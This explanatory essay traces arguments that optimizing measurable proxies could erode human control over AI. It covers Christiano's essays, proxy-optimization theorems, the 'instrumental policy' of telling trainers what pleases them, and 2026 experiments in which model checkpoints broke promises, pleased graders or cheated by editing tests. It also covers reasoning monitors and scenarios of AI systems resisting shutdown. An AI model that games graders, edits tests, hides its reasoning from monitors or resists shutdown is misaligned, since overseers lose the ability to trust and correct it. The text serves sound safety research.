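# Whether optimizing measurable short-term preferences leads to a gradual loss of human control

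## Short-term preferences, proxies and Christiano's 2019 argument

Developers train many AI systems toward results they can check quickly, like clicks, sales and user ratings. People also care about things that nobody can check quickly, such as whether advice was sound or whether their society is heading somewhere they would endorse. Some AI safety researchers argue that as machines take over more work, the goals that are quick to check will crowd out the others. People could then lose the ability to steer their common future while getting, at each step, more or less what they asked for. Paul Christiano made an early and much-discussed version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate.

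For example, a user who is thinking of quitting a job asks an AI assistant for advice. The assistant replies warmly and confidently that the plan is good, and the user gives it a thumbs-up. The developer collects millions of these ratings and adjusts the assistant to earn more of them. Each rating records how someone felt a minute after reading the answer. It may take two years to find out whether quitting was wise, and by then nobody will trace the outcome back to the assistant's advice.

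### Terms

The request and the thumbs-up both reveal a short-term preference, which is what a person wants now or soon, as shown by their choices, ratings or requests. A preference on reflection is what the same person would want if better informed and given time to think. The two often agree. Someone who asks for help with a broken spreadsheet formula wants a working formula now and would still want one on reflection, but the two preferences may differ in the career case.

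The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the thing they care about. A proxy tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Exam results, for example, measure learning fairly well until a school's funding depends on them and its teachers start drilling students for the exam.

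Intent alignment is a property of a single AI system. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI research podcast AXRP, Christiano defined it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* he separates this from working out which thing is right. An aligned AI would try to work that out too, but like a human assistant it might fail. So an intent-aligned assistant can still give bad career advice. An assistant that tries to get a thumbs-up when its user wanted honest advice is not intent-aligned, even when its advice happens to be good.

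Human control here means people's ability to deliberately steer society's long-run course and to reverse mistakes. This is broader than the usual technical notion. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), for instance, studies whether an agent follows a human overseer's instructions, including instructions to shut down, without improperly influencing the overseer. A society could be able to shut down every machine and still lack control in the broader sense if nobody could tell when to do so.

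### The case for serving short-term preferences

Two years before his warning, Christiano argued for building AI around short-term preferences. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he proposed that AI systems should serve what their users want in the near term, including the wish to stay informed and in charge, and leave deeper values for people to settle later. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their own preferences and keep effective control of their resources. He calls an agent "act-based" if it follows the user's short-term preferences. Such an agent switches off when its overseer presses the off button, simply because the overseer prefers that at that moment.

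In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano argues that nobody knows how to teach a machine what people ultimately value. A maximally ambitious system would have to learn preferences so complete that it could rebuild the kind of civilization people want if humanity vanished tomorrow. It would need positions on population ethics and on which creatures matter, where people are unsure and often contradict themselves. A narrow system has to learn preferences such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday and not wanting to inconvenience anyone. But people also have weightier narrow goals, such as staying in control of the AI they deploy and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An AI that served those goals well would leave its users able to work out what they ultimately value.

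Christiano also thought this design would tolerate errors. An AI with even a rough picture of what its overseer wants in the near term would know that the overseer wants it to become more accurate, so it would help to correct that picture. Christiano describes this as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many imperfect starting points lead toward the same acceptable place. By contrast, if an AI has learned its overseer's long-term values slightly wrong and cooperates only because cooperation serves those values, the small discrepancy makes the two adversaries. He adds that an AI could recognise most manipulation fairly easily, since judging from a description of a plan whether it misleads someone is easier than inventing the deception. He restricts this claim mostly to situations like those in training, and leaves reliability elsewhere to other methods.

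All of this depends on a particular reading of "preference" that readers found confusing. A short post titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* defines the relevant preference as what a person would want to happen in the near term if they had a long time to think about it. "Short-term" therefore limits what the preference is about, but not how much thinking goes into it. The post uses the chess-playing program AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network picks without searching ahead, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after searching through many continuations.

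Christiano needed the qualification because a user who has lost control of a situation may be unable to tell, and will report being perfectly happy with it. Maximizing that report is therefore not the same as serving the user's wish to be in control. Since Christiano did not propose optimizing measured satisfaction, evidence against satisfaction scores does not by itself refute his proposal. Such evidence can, however, cast doubt on whether developers are able to build what he described when ratings are the training data they have.

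In *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, he also conceded that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, so the users have to be wise, roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He hoped that people with AI help could stay close to that level, and meant the arrangement to last at most until society had become perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. The idea still has some support. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post for readers who doubt the training method Christiano proposed, takes up the intuition that such an AI would not lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to.

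### Part I of "What failure looks like"

Christiano's 2019 essay describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. Part II concerns a separate problem, in which AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake and eventually turn on their operators. Part I, "You get what you measure", does not assume that AI systems seek influence in this way.

Christiano's argument begins with an example about an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever will get him to vote for her. Both methods succeed because the result is easy to observe soon afterwards. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, based on whether her victory would bring about the society he wants, can't rely on trial and error because nobody can score the trials. They need to understand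 what they are doing and why it should turn out well, and they can use data only if they know what to conclude from it.

Christiano gives five pairs of goals that divide along this line:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live well |
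| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

In every row, the left-hand goal is a reasonable proxy for the right-hand one as long as nobody optimizes it too hard. For example, people who know more generally feel less uncertain, but soothing people has the same effect on the score and is usually easier.

Christiano acknowledges that institutions have long favoured measurable goals. He claims that machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue these goals and how well they can pursue others, because it lets them try many more strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. Suppose the assistant from the career example writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest predicted rating, where the rating is the sum of two unrelated qualities, usefulness and charm,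 which vary from draft to draft along bell curves of equal width. On average, the best of 10 drafts will be about 1.1 standard deviations above a typical draft in both usefulness and charm, and the best of 1,000 will be about 2.3 above in both. As the number of drafts grows, the rating therefore overstates usefulness by more, but the user also gets a more useful draft.

Christiano's conclusion therefore requires more than a noisy proxy. There must be strategies that raise the score while damaging what it stands for, and a search wide enough to find them. Manipulation is his main candidate, and it appears in nearly all his examples of proxies diverging from what they stand for. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until manipulating customers and capturing regulators becomes more profitable. Investors try to use their gains to change the world, but end up with advisers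 who persuade them that they have. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Legislators pass laws optimized to look like solutions, and the easiest way to make a law look like a solution is to weaken the public's ability to see the problem.

Christiano expects people to notice some of this and, for a while, to correct it by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc rules against abuse. But as the system grows more complex, finding and fixing bad proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people hand that job to trial and error as well. The developer in the career example might notice flattery and add a second score for candour. Later it might need an AI to design the candour test, and would pick whichever AI produced the most convincing results. The repairs would then also be optimized for a measurable target, which is how convincing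 they look. Eventually, Christiano expects, millions of systems that each pursue something simple would together resist large-scale reform.

Christiano doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would have a vague sense of it, and populist movements might push for reform without knowing what to reform. A state that tried to slow these changes would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would have good reason to disagree, since people really would be getting richer for a time, and the forces taking control from them would look much like corporate lobbying. Human reasoning would continue but have less and less effect on society's direction.

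The essay contains no data and few particulars. Even Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who found its stories more compelling than most, agreed in a later review that it had few concrete details. Its predictions are also hard to test. If the early stages look like ordinary lobbying and metric-chasing, a world on this path will look for years like a world with its usual problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events.

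### Objections and replies

Tobias Baumann raised the same point sceptically, asking why powerful AI should make things worse when humans, especially in organizations, already optimize what is easy to measure. He argued that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to techniques that try a bunch of things and do more of what works. He agreed that AI need not be biased toward measurable goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. His argument is therefore a forecast about one way of building AI, and better training methods could make it wrong, though Christiano thinks that finding them amounts, in some real sense, to solving alignment.

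Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, thought the slow decline would hardly get started because partial alignment is unstable. If people have fairly well aligned AI, they will immediately use it to make better aligned AI, and will collectively undo most damage like that done by click-maximizing on Facebook. If they can no longer undo it, they will go on to lose nearly all control. A commenter called SoerenMind answered that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, as with any other task. Shulman's plan works if the systems produce solutions that people can check, but if people can check solutions to a problem that hard, supervising AI was never so difficult and there was less to worry about in the first place. This objection seems right as far as it goes, and the dispute then depends on the factual question of how much alignment research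 has results that people can verify. SoerenMind granted that a single system both somewhat smarter than people and somewhat aligned might be enough to start a cycle of improving alignment.

Shah's own objection was that Part I assumes human reasoning stays about as strong as it is now while AI improves. Shah expected that people would, by default, use AI to reason better, and Christiano's 2017 proposal relies on the same hope. The first two rows of the table show the difficulty. If developers tune a reasoning aid on whether users feel clearer afterwards, they are optimizing for the easy goal, and users are badly placed to notice. Shah's optimism is better founded where users can check answers against something other than their own impression, as with a computer program or a short-term forecast.

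Donald Hobson argued that a system that learns by trial and error must get caught gaming its objective before it learns to do so undetected. For example, a system told to reduce crime figures might first make the crime report form longer, and people would soon notice. Many such failures would make people mistrust these systems, which would slow their spread. This is a good reason to expect warnings but a weaker reason to expect safety, because each patch removes only the tricks that people can see. Hobson himself concedes that after enough rounds the system would find a method nobody noticed.

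At the end of 2019 the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky collected three further objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, but considered none of them decisive. One was that people apply a new tool too widely, see the absurd results and pull back, and Grue_Slinky saw no reason why machine learning should be different. The example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig later resolved to eat whatever the algorithm prescribed. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, and after he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. One commenter replied that Dantzig could ignore the computer's recommendations, whereas a deployed learning system acts in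 the world and makes subtler mistakes. Another thought that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for something like 90 percent of the economy, a condition with no real precedent. The story does show that this kind of correction depends heavily on errors being absurd, since Dantzig would have stayed longer on a diet that tasted good and slowly ruined his health.

Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the predicted decline, although machine learning was already in wide use. Commenters offered the disputes over unfair classifiers as one example, since fairness is hard to measure. Another was Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms change their users to make their clicks more predictable. Russell's example was disputed; according to the same discussion, Yann LeCun had said that Facebook changed its approach some time before. Neither side had much evidence, and what was available in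 2019 came from recommendation feeds and classifiers, before hundreds of millions of people took advice from conversational assistants.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* ends by questioning why measurability should be singled out. Deep learning at the time was also weak where data were scarce and poor at learning about causes, and either weakness could support a similarly gloomy story. A commenter replied that engineers would probably overcome those weaknesses, while the gap between what people measure and what they mean was the most likely to remain. Progress since 2019 has favoured the first of these predictions. The commenter was also hopeful about closing the gap, and expected models to learn to do what people mean.

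That commenter also pictured an outcome in which everyone alive leads a great life, better from moment to moment than today, but has little say over the future. The commenter had described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, all of whom instead took Part I to describe a world that would be worse to live in. The difference affects what would count as evidence, because in the commenter's version surveys of well-being would never detect the loss of control.

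### What Christiano conceded

Shulman also objected that the essay's quiet tone misled people. A journalist at Vox had read it as a story without robot armies, whereas Shulman thought that AI systems would end up controlling all the military force that mattered. Christiano agreed that they would, but defended the emphasis of Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions that lead to videos human raters find acceptable. He worried that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because by then people could not understand the facts needed to see the problem. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had described how an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano thought this would happen late, since most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize.

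Christiano made a more serious concession about timing, admitting that Part I is misleading because it reads like the story of a long decline. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration of technology, and an overt takeover to follow soon after people lost control. The interval might be "O(year)", meaning on the order of a year. He focused on it because he saw it as the last period in which anyone could still act. In a later remark, which a reader quoted under the essay, he said he regards misaligned power-seeking as the main way in which the failures of Part I become locked in, that is, impossible to change even if most people want to. In his view, then, optimizing proxies brings society close to losing control, and something closer to Part II makes the loss permanent.

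Christiano did not think any of this was the most likely future. "My median outcome is that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe," he told Shulman. The quiet failure was his middle case among the scenarios where they don't. In it, people prevent overt disasters, such as sabotaged sensors and killings, at least for a long while, but miss the less obvious ones.

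## 2020: What people cannot check, and whether mistakes could be reversed

Christiano's 2019 essay did not say exactly when optimizing a proxy does harm. In the earlier example of an assistant that sends the highest-rated of many drafts, choosing from more drafts helped the user less than the ratings indicated, but it still helped, because usefulness and charm were unrelated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a worse case, in which the things people value compete for the same resources.

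### When a proxy does harm

In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's true utility U rises with each one. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. Since C also rises with every attribute, more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A designer gives a machine a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

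If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute that the proxy includes and raise the proxy's value, so the process would not have settled yet.

Suppose the developer of the career-advice assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between making answers pleasant (a) and checking that the advice is sound (b). The true value to users is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either task adds less than the one before. User ratings reflect only √a. The developer starts with 3 units on each task and has 4 left to assign.

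| Effort (a, b) | Proxy, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| (7, 3) | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the spare effort goes into pleasantness, and users benefit. Once that runs out, ratings can rise only if effort moves away from checking, and the true value ends up lower than it began, even though the proxy rises throughout. In this example, limited resources are enough to make the proxy go wrong without manipulation, which was Christiano's main explanation of how proxies fail.

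Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but put only two of these into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, overall value eventually falls below its starting point.

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level. For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The lower limit of at least one omitted attribute must also be low enough for things to get very bad before the attribute reaches it. When both conditions hold, the optimization method does not affect the outcome. The career-advice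 example is milder because effort on checking cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds the theorem too weak because it shows only that optimization would do great harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. For example, a developer who starts with 2 units on each task goes from a true value of 2.83 to 3.16, which is better than doing nothing. He also finds the theorem too strong because its compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

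Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best possible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state in which it hits the floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then makes things worse than they are today. In the career-advice example, the best split is 5 and 5, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the developer starts. Actual Balance holds if the developer starts at 3 and 3, but not at 2 and 2.

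Christiano's argument therefore depends on the factual premise that society now has something that nobody measures well and whose loss no measured gain could make up for. People's ability to correct their mistakes is a plausible candidate. Even if the premise holds, the mathematics describes where optimization ends but not how long it takes to get there, and Neth notes that outside events may stop the process first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper was accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, whose 2020 meta-review also included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

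Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the machine can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. People can also keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. A developer who noticed the problem at 7 and 3 could start rewarding soundness, and effort would move back toward an even split. This second remedy works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their changes to the proxy.

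Neth objects that this second remedy requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, even though they use proxies because they can't do this. Neth thinks it is more workable to follow a more modest rule and stop optimizing when things start to get worse. This rule still requires people to know whether things are getting worse.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano wrote about this difficulty in 2020, calling it "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it, given other accessible information. It is also accessible by transfer if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right provides it as well. For example, a model trained to predict events over the next day might also predict events over the next year, though Christiano was unsure about this case. Everything else is inaccessible. People can check what Alice says but not what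 she is thinking, and it is easier for them to check whether an argument convinces them than whether it is correct. A model may still use inaccessible facts internally, because they help it predict accessible ones.

Suppose a model, M, predicts Alice's behaviour very well and relies on a detailed internal picture of her state of mind. Its trainers want to ask it, "Is Alice happy?" They hope to get M*, a model that uses all of M's information about Alice and reports it honestly. They can't check the answer, so they reward correct answers to questions they can check, and consistent, plausible answers to the rest. M fails this test because it does not produce coherent stories about Alice's feelings.

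However, another model, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy, also passes. It replaces "Is Alice happy?" with a question about which answer would most please the person training it. A model that predicts people well can already answer that question, so this policy may require adding less to the model than M* needs to translate honestly. Once the model can predict its trainers well, the instrumental policy scores at least as well as M*, and better wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to them. With perfect checks the two would score equally, and the trainers would have little influence over which one they got.

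In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Alex Flint imagines people who have not discovered Newton's laws. They train a model to predict the positions of the planets and then ask it to explain the planets' motion. Because they don't know the laws, they can reward its explanations only for being short and sounding plausible. A commenter doubted that such a model would have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made good predictions without them. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Christiano's argument requires only that a model rely on information its trainers cannot extract from it.

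Christiano also imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, comparing two options on an easily checked metric and keeping the winner. The company would deplete everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose customers' goodwill, its research would stall, and it would get into trouble with regulators. In the proxy model's terms, the omitted attributes would fall toward their minimum values.

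Asking AI systems only for modest, near-term help, as Christiano proposed in 2017, may not avoid these problems, because people would still need to know which plan would leave them in a good position next year, and that may itself be inaccessible. When the year is over, they can look at their bank statements and satisfaction surveys, but these may not reveal that the plan leaked critical information, alienated an ally or ran up hidden debts, and rivals may have worked to hide such harm. Even the bank statement shows only a number, while the owner cares about who effectively controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money. The 2017 proposal counts keeping control of one's resources among people's short-term preferences, so it depends on facts like these.

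Whether people would then lose control depends on competition. Christiano's idea of strategy-stealing is that for every strategy an AI could use to bring about some arbitrary outcome, there may be an equally competitive one that gets people what they want in the long run. If so, people whose AI systems use that strategy need not fall behind, but they have to recognise it. They could fall behind if AI systems can identify the plan that yields the most paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal, while nobody can find out which plan leads to human flourishing.

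Christiano sets three conditions for danger. People must care about inaccessible facts, using those facts must bring a competitive advantage, and some AI systems must be able to use them to gain influence, for instance because they pursue an accessible long-term goal. Without such systems, people would miss an opportunity but would not be outcompeted. The third condition is the most contestable, because it assumes that someone builds machines with ambitious long-term goals, deliberately or by accident. It also brings the argument closer to Part II of the 2019 essay. Christiano takes it seriously because people need one particular quantity to be accessible, whereas almost any accessible long-term goal could make a machine dangerous.

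### Possible ways out

Christiano called his argument informal and thought there was a reasonable chance of finding a solution in one of its gaps. An earlier version of a model might help check the next one before it learned to answer strategically. Trainers might also exploit the extra work the instrumental policy does, since it first figures out what is true and then decides what to say. However, favouring the model that computes least would make it less competitive. Two models might also be trained to give the same account without communicating, in the hope that the truth would be the easiest account to agree on, but he thought this unlikely to work. He was especially wary of relying on a smart model not to understand its own situation. Seeing even crudely what a model was doing internally might help separate honest answers from strategic ones, but in 2020 he knew of no concrete proposal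 for doing that well enough.

Flint thinks people have to examine how AI systems work internally. Machine learning researchers usually set up a test and search a huge space of possible programs for one that passes. Flint reads Christiano's argument as a compelling case against building sophisticated systems this way, because a test of outputs cannot pick out an honest model. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves from principles they understand, and Flint would like AI researchers to do this more. Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, and that his main hope for design was that AI systems might do the designing. A commenter added that even a system whose builders understood every part of it at the start would become opaque after it had learned from reading a book.

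### Tests of grader-pleasing in 2026

The instrumental policy was a thought experiment in 2020. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have since tested for something close to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs.

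The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of acting and another authority, such as the users or the company's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed in the direction the grader rewards in each copy's documents. They needed the conflict because a model that learns only that the grader rewards a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

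Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke this promise. In each condition, the documents describe OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

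| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. On neutral questions of coding style, the grader's influence also grew over training on average across 14 evaluations, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4.

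The method also gave sensible results on models whose training the researchers knew more about. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one particular authority, the method usually identified that authority, but it did worse with the model trained to please users.

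These results support an important step in Christiano's argument because they show that ordinary training can tie a model's behaviour more closely to its grader's verdict than to what its developers want. The evidence that this tendency grew during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and does not show how models behave after safety training. The researchers could also check what the model did in every case. They could not do this for a question like the one about Alice, where an honest model and a reward-seeking one could give the same answer.

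Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for checking the model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has turned from trying to fully explain neural networks toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

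Researchers therefore now have the kind of tools Christiano lacked. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that reads out concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model never mentioned grading in those episodes. Lindsey thinks improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors is increasingly urgent. They could show that a model had its grader in mind when it answered, but people would still have to find out the true answer.

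### Whether people could undo the damage

If people could always replace a failing proxy once they noticed the failure, the harm would be temporary. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes five mechanisms that could stop them from doing so and lead to lock-in.

Competition can keep a harmful system running even when the people in charge see the harm. In Clarke's example, a police chief realises that a crime-prediction algorithm is biased, but giving it up would raise reported crime and might damage the chief's career. Regulatory capture can have the same effect, when those who profit from such systems lobby against restrictions. It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong, because the indicators that AI systems optimize will look good, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

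Clarke expects these pressures mainly to delay a correction, and thinks dependency and opposition would do more to make the situation permanent. Clarke's example of dependency is research suggesting that electricity would make the distant future worse. People would look for modifications and try to refute the research, but they probably wouldn't switch the power off. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would close most of its medical and law schools, and people would lose the skills needed to take over again.

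The AI systems themselves would resist being switched off, because that would lower the scores they pursue. How far they could go depends on how general they are. A system that minimizes each day's complaints to the police might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents' attention or cut funding for research on alternatives. Clarke therefore thinks people have better prospects with narrow systems. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that long-term planning brings large economic and military returns, so companies and states have strong incentives to build general systems.

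Rohin Shah thought that dependency and opposition captured the reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms mattered less. He also doubted the policing example, because people might on reflection prefer lower crime with a biased algorithm to higher crime with biased humans. Clarke accepted the point. They also discussed whether people would notice a failing proxy in time. Clarke had argued that human institutions are usually transparent enough for people to catch someone tampering with the figures. Shah answered that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, though a single system would probably be harder to understand than the whole institution it replaced. Another commenter pointed out that people can at least ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

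The closest historical parallel in Clarke's essay is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. Early contact was mostly peaceful and left the Māori better off economically. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. But together the tribes were giving up their influence for little in return. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated land and fought wars against the Māori.

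Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. It shows how a people can lose control of its future through trades that benefit each tribe at the time. But the British wanted land and settlement for themselves, and they used force to get them. A system that pursues a simple daily score has much less reason to do anything similar, so the end of the story fits Part II of Christiano's essay better than Part I. Clarke also picked precedents in which the mechanisms operated, and suggests that future work look for cases in which they did not.

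Faster change could prompt people to act sooner, and Clarke suspects this would have happened with climate change if its effects had appeared faster. But very fast change could leave no time to act on a warning. On balance, Clarke leans toward thinking that faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. Clarke's analysis assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, but Clarke worries in a footnote that the same scenario could happen even if it were solved.

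## 2025: The argument that people could lose control even if each AI does what it is asked

Clarke worried that people could lose control even after researchers had solved intent alignment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed this worry into a full argument. They posted *Gradual Disempowerment* in January and published a version in July at ICML, a machine learning conference, as a position paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a step-by-step, eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states. In their account, this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power.

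### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large societal systems such as markets and governments currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
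4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Suppose the company behind the career-advice assistant decides to make it as addictive as possible. Customers can respond explicitly by cancelling their subscriptions. But the company also needs engineers, some of whom will object. A few may quit, and one may talk to a journalist. This safeguard exists, though nobody designed it, because the company can't build its product without people who have views of their own. If AI agents write the code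 instead, the company saves money and the safeguard disappears. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

Explicit influence also depends partly on implicit influence. Customers need wages to be able to choose where to spend their money, and a vote counts for more when the government needs voters' cooperation.

### The economy, culture and states

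In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and labour receives about 60 percent of income, so people steer the economy as both buyers and workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, but the AI considered in the paper can do nearly all paid work, including management. A firm that keeps slower and more expensive human staff would lose business to one that replaces them with AI. AI workers are also easy to copy, regulators are slow, and people stop training for professions they expect AI to take over.

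People might benefit from this for a long time. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If it grows tenfold while labour's share falls to 10 percent, workers receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but direct only a tenth of the economy's income. This is relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI systems but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, the workers' 100 units will buy only as many necessities as 33 did before, fewer than their original 60 bought.

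Culture, in the paper's sense, includes beliefs, norms, art and stories. Until recently, people had to create and pass on all of it. This limited how harmful it could become, because a movement that ruined its followers would run out of people to spread it. AI can now write the stories, choose who sees them and discuss them afterwards. The paper raises concerns about AI companions and about content tuned to appeal to people. A lonely user may find a companion more patient than any friend, and its developer will keep whichever version brings users back most often. The users get the company they want, but if millions of people come to prefer AI companions, norms of friendship and family life will change without anyone having argued that they should.

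States have also needed people. Even a dictator relies on them to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law. Because people can refuse, rulers have a reason to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources. These states need little from their citizens and tend to give them less say. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would be in a similar position. The comparison is suggestive but loose, since oil revenue does not always reduce citizens' say. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work for most other things.

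Today these systems also restrain one another. Governments break up monopolies, voters remove governments, and newspapers expose wrongdoing by companies and governments. The fifth claim is that these restraints could all fail at once. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, a government that depended on their taxes would hesitate to regulate them, and media tuned to hold attention might leave voters misinformed or simply content.

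*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes explicit that such a loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way of regaining their influence. The 2025 paper supports this part of the case less well. It explains in detail why influence might decline, but it infers that the decline would be irreversible mainly from the way the systems reinforce one another, much as Clarke inferred lock-in from dependency and opposition.

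### Where short-term preferences come in

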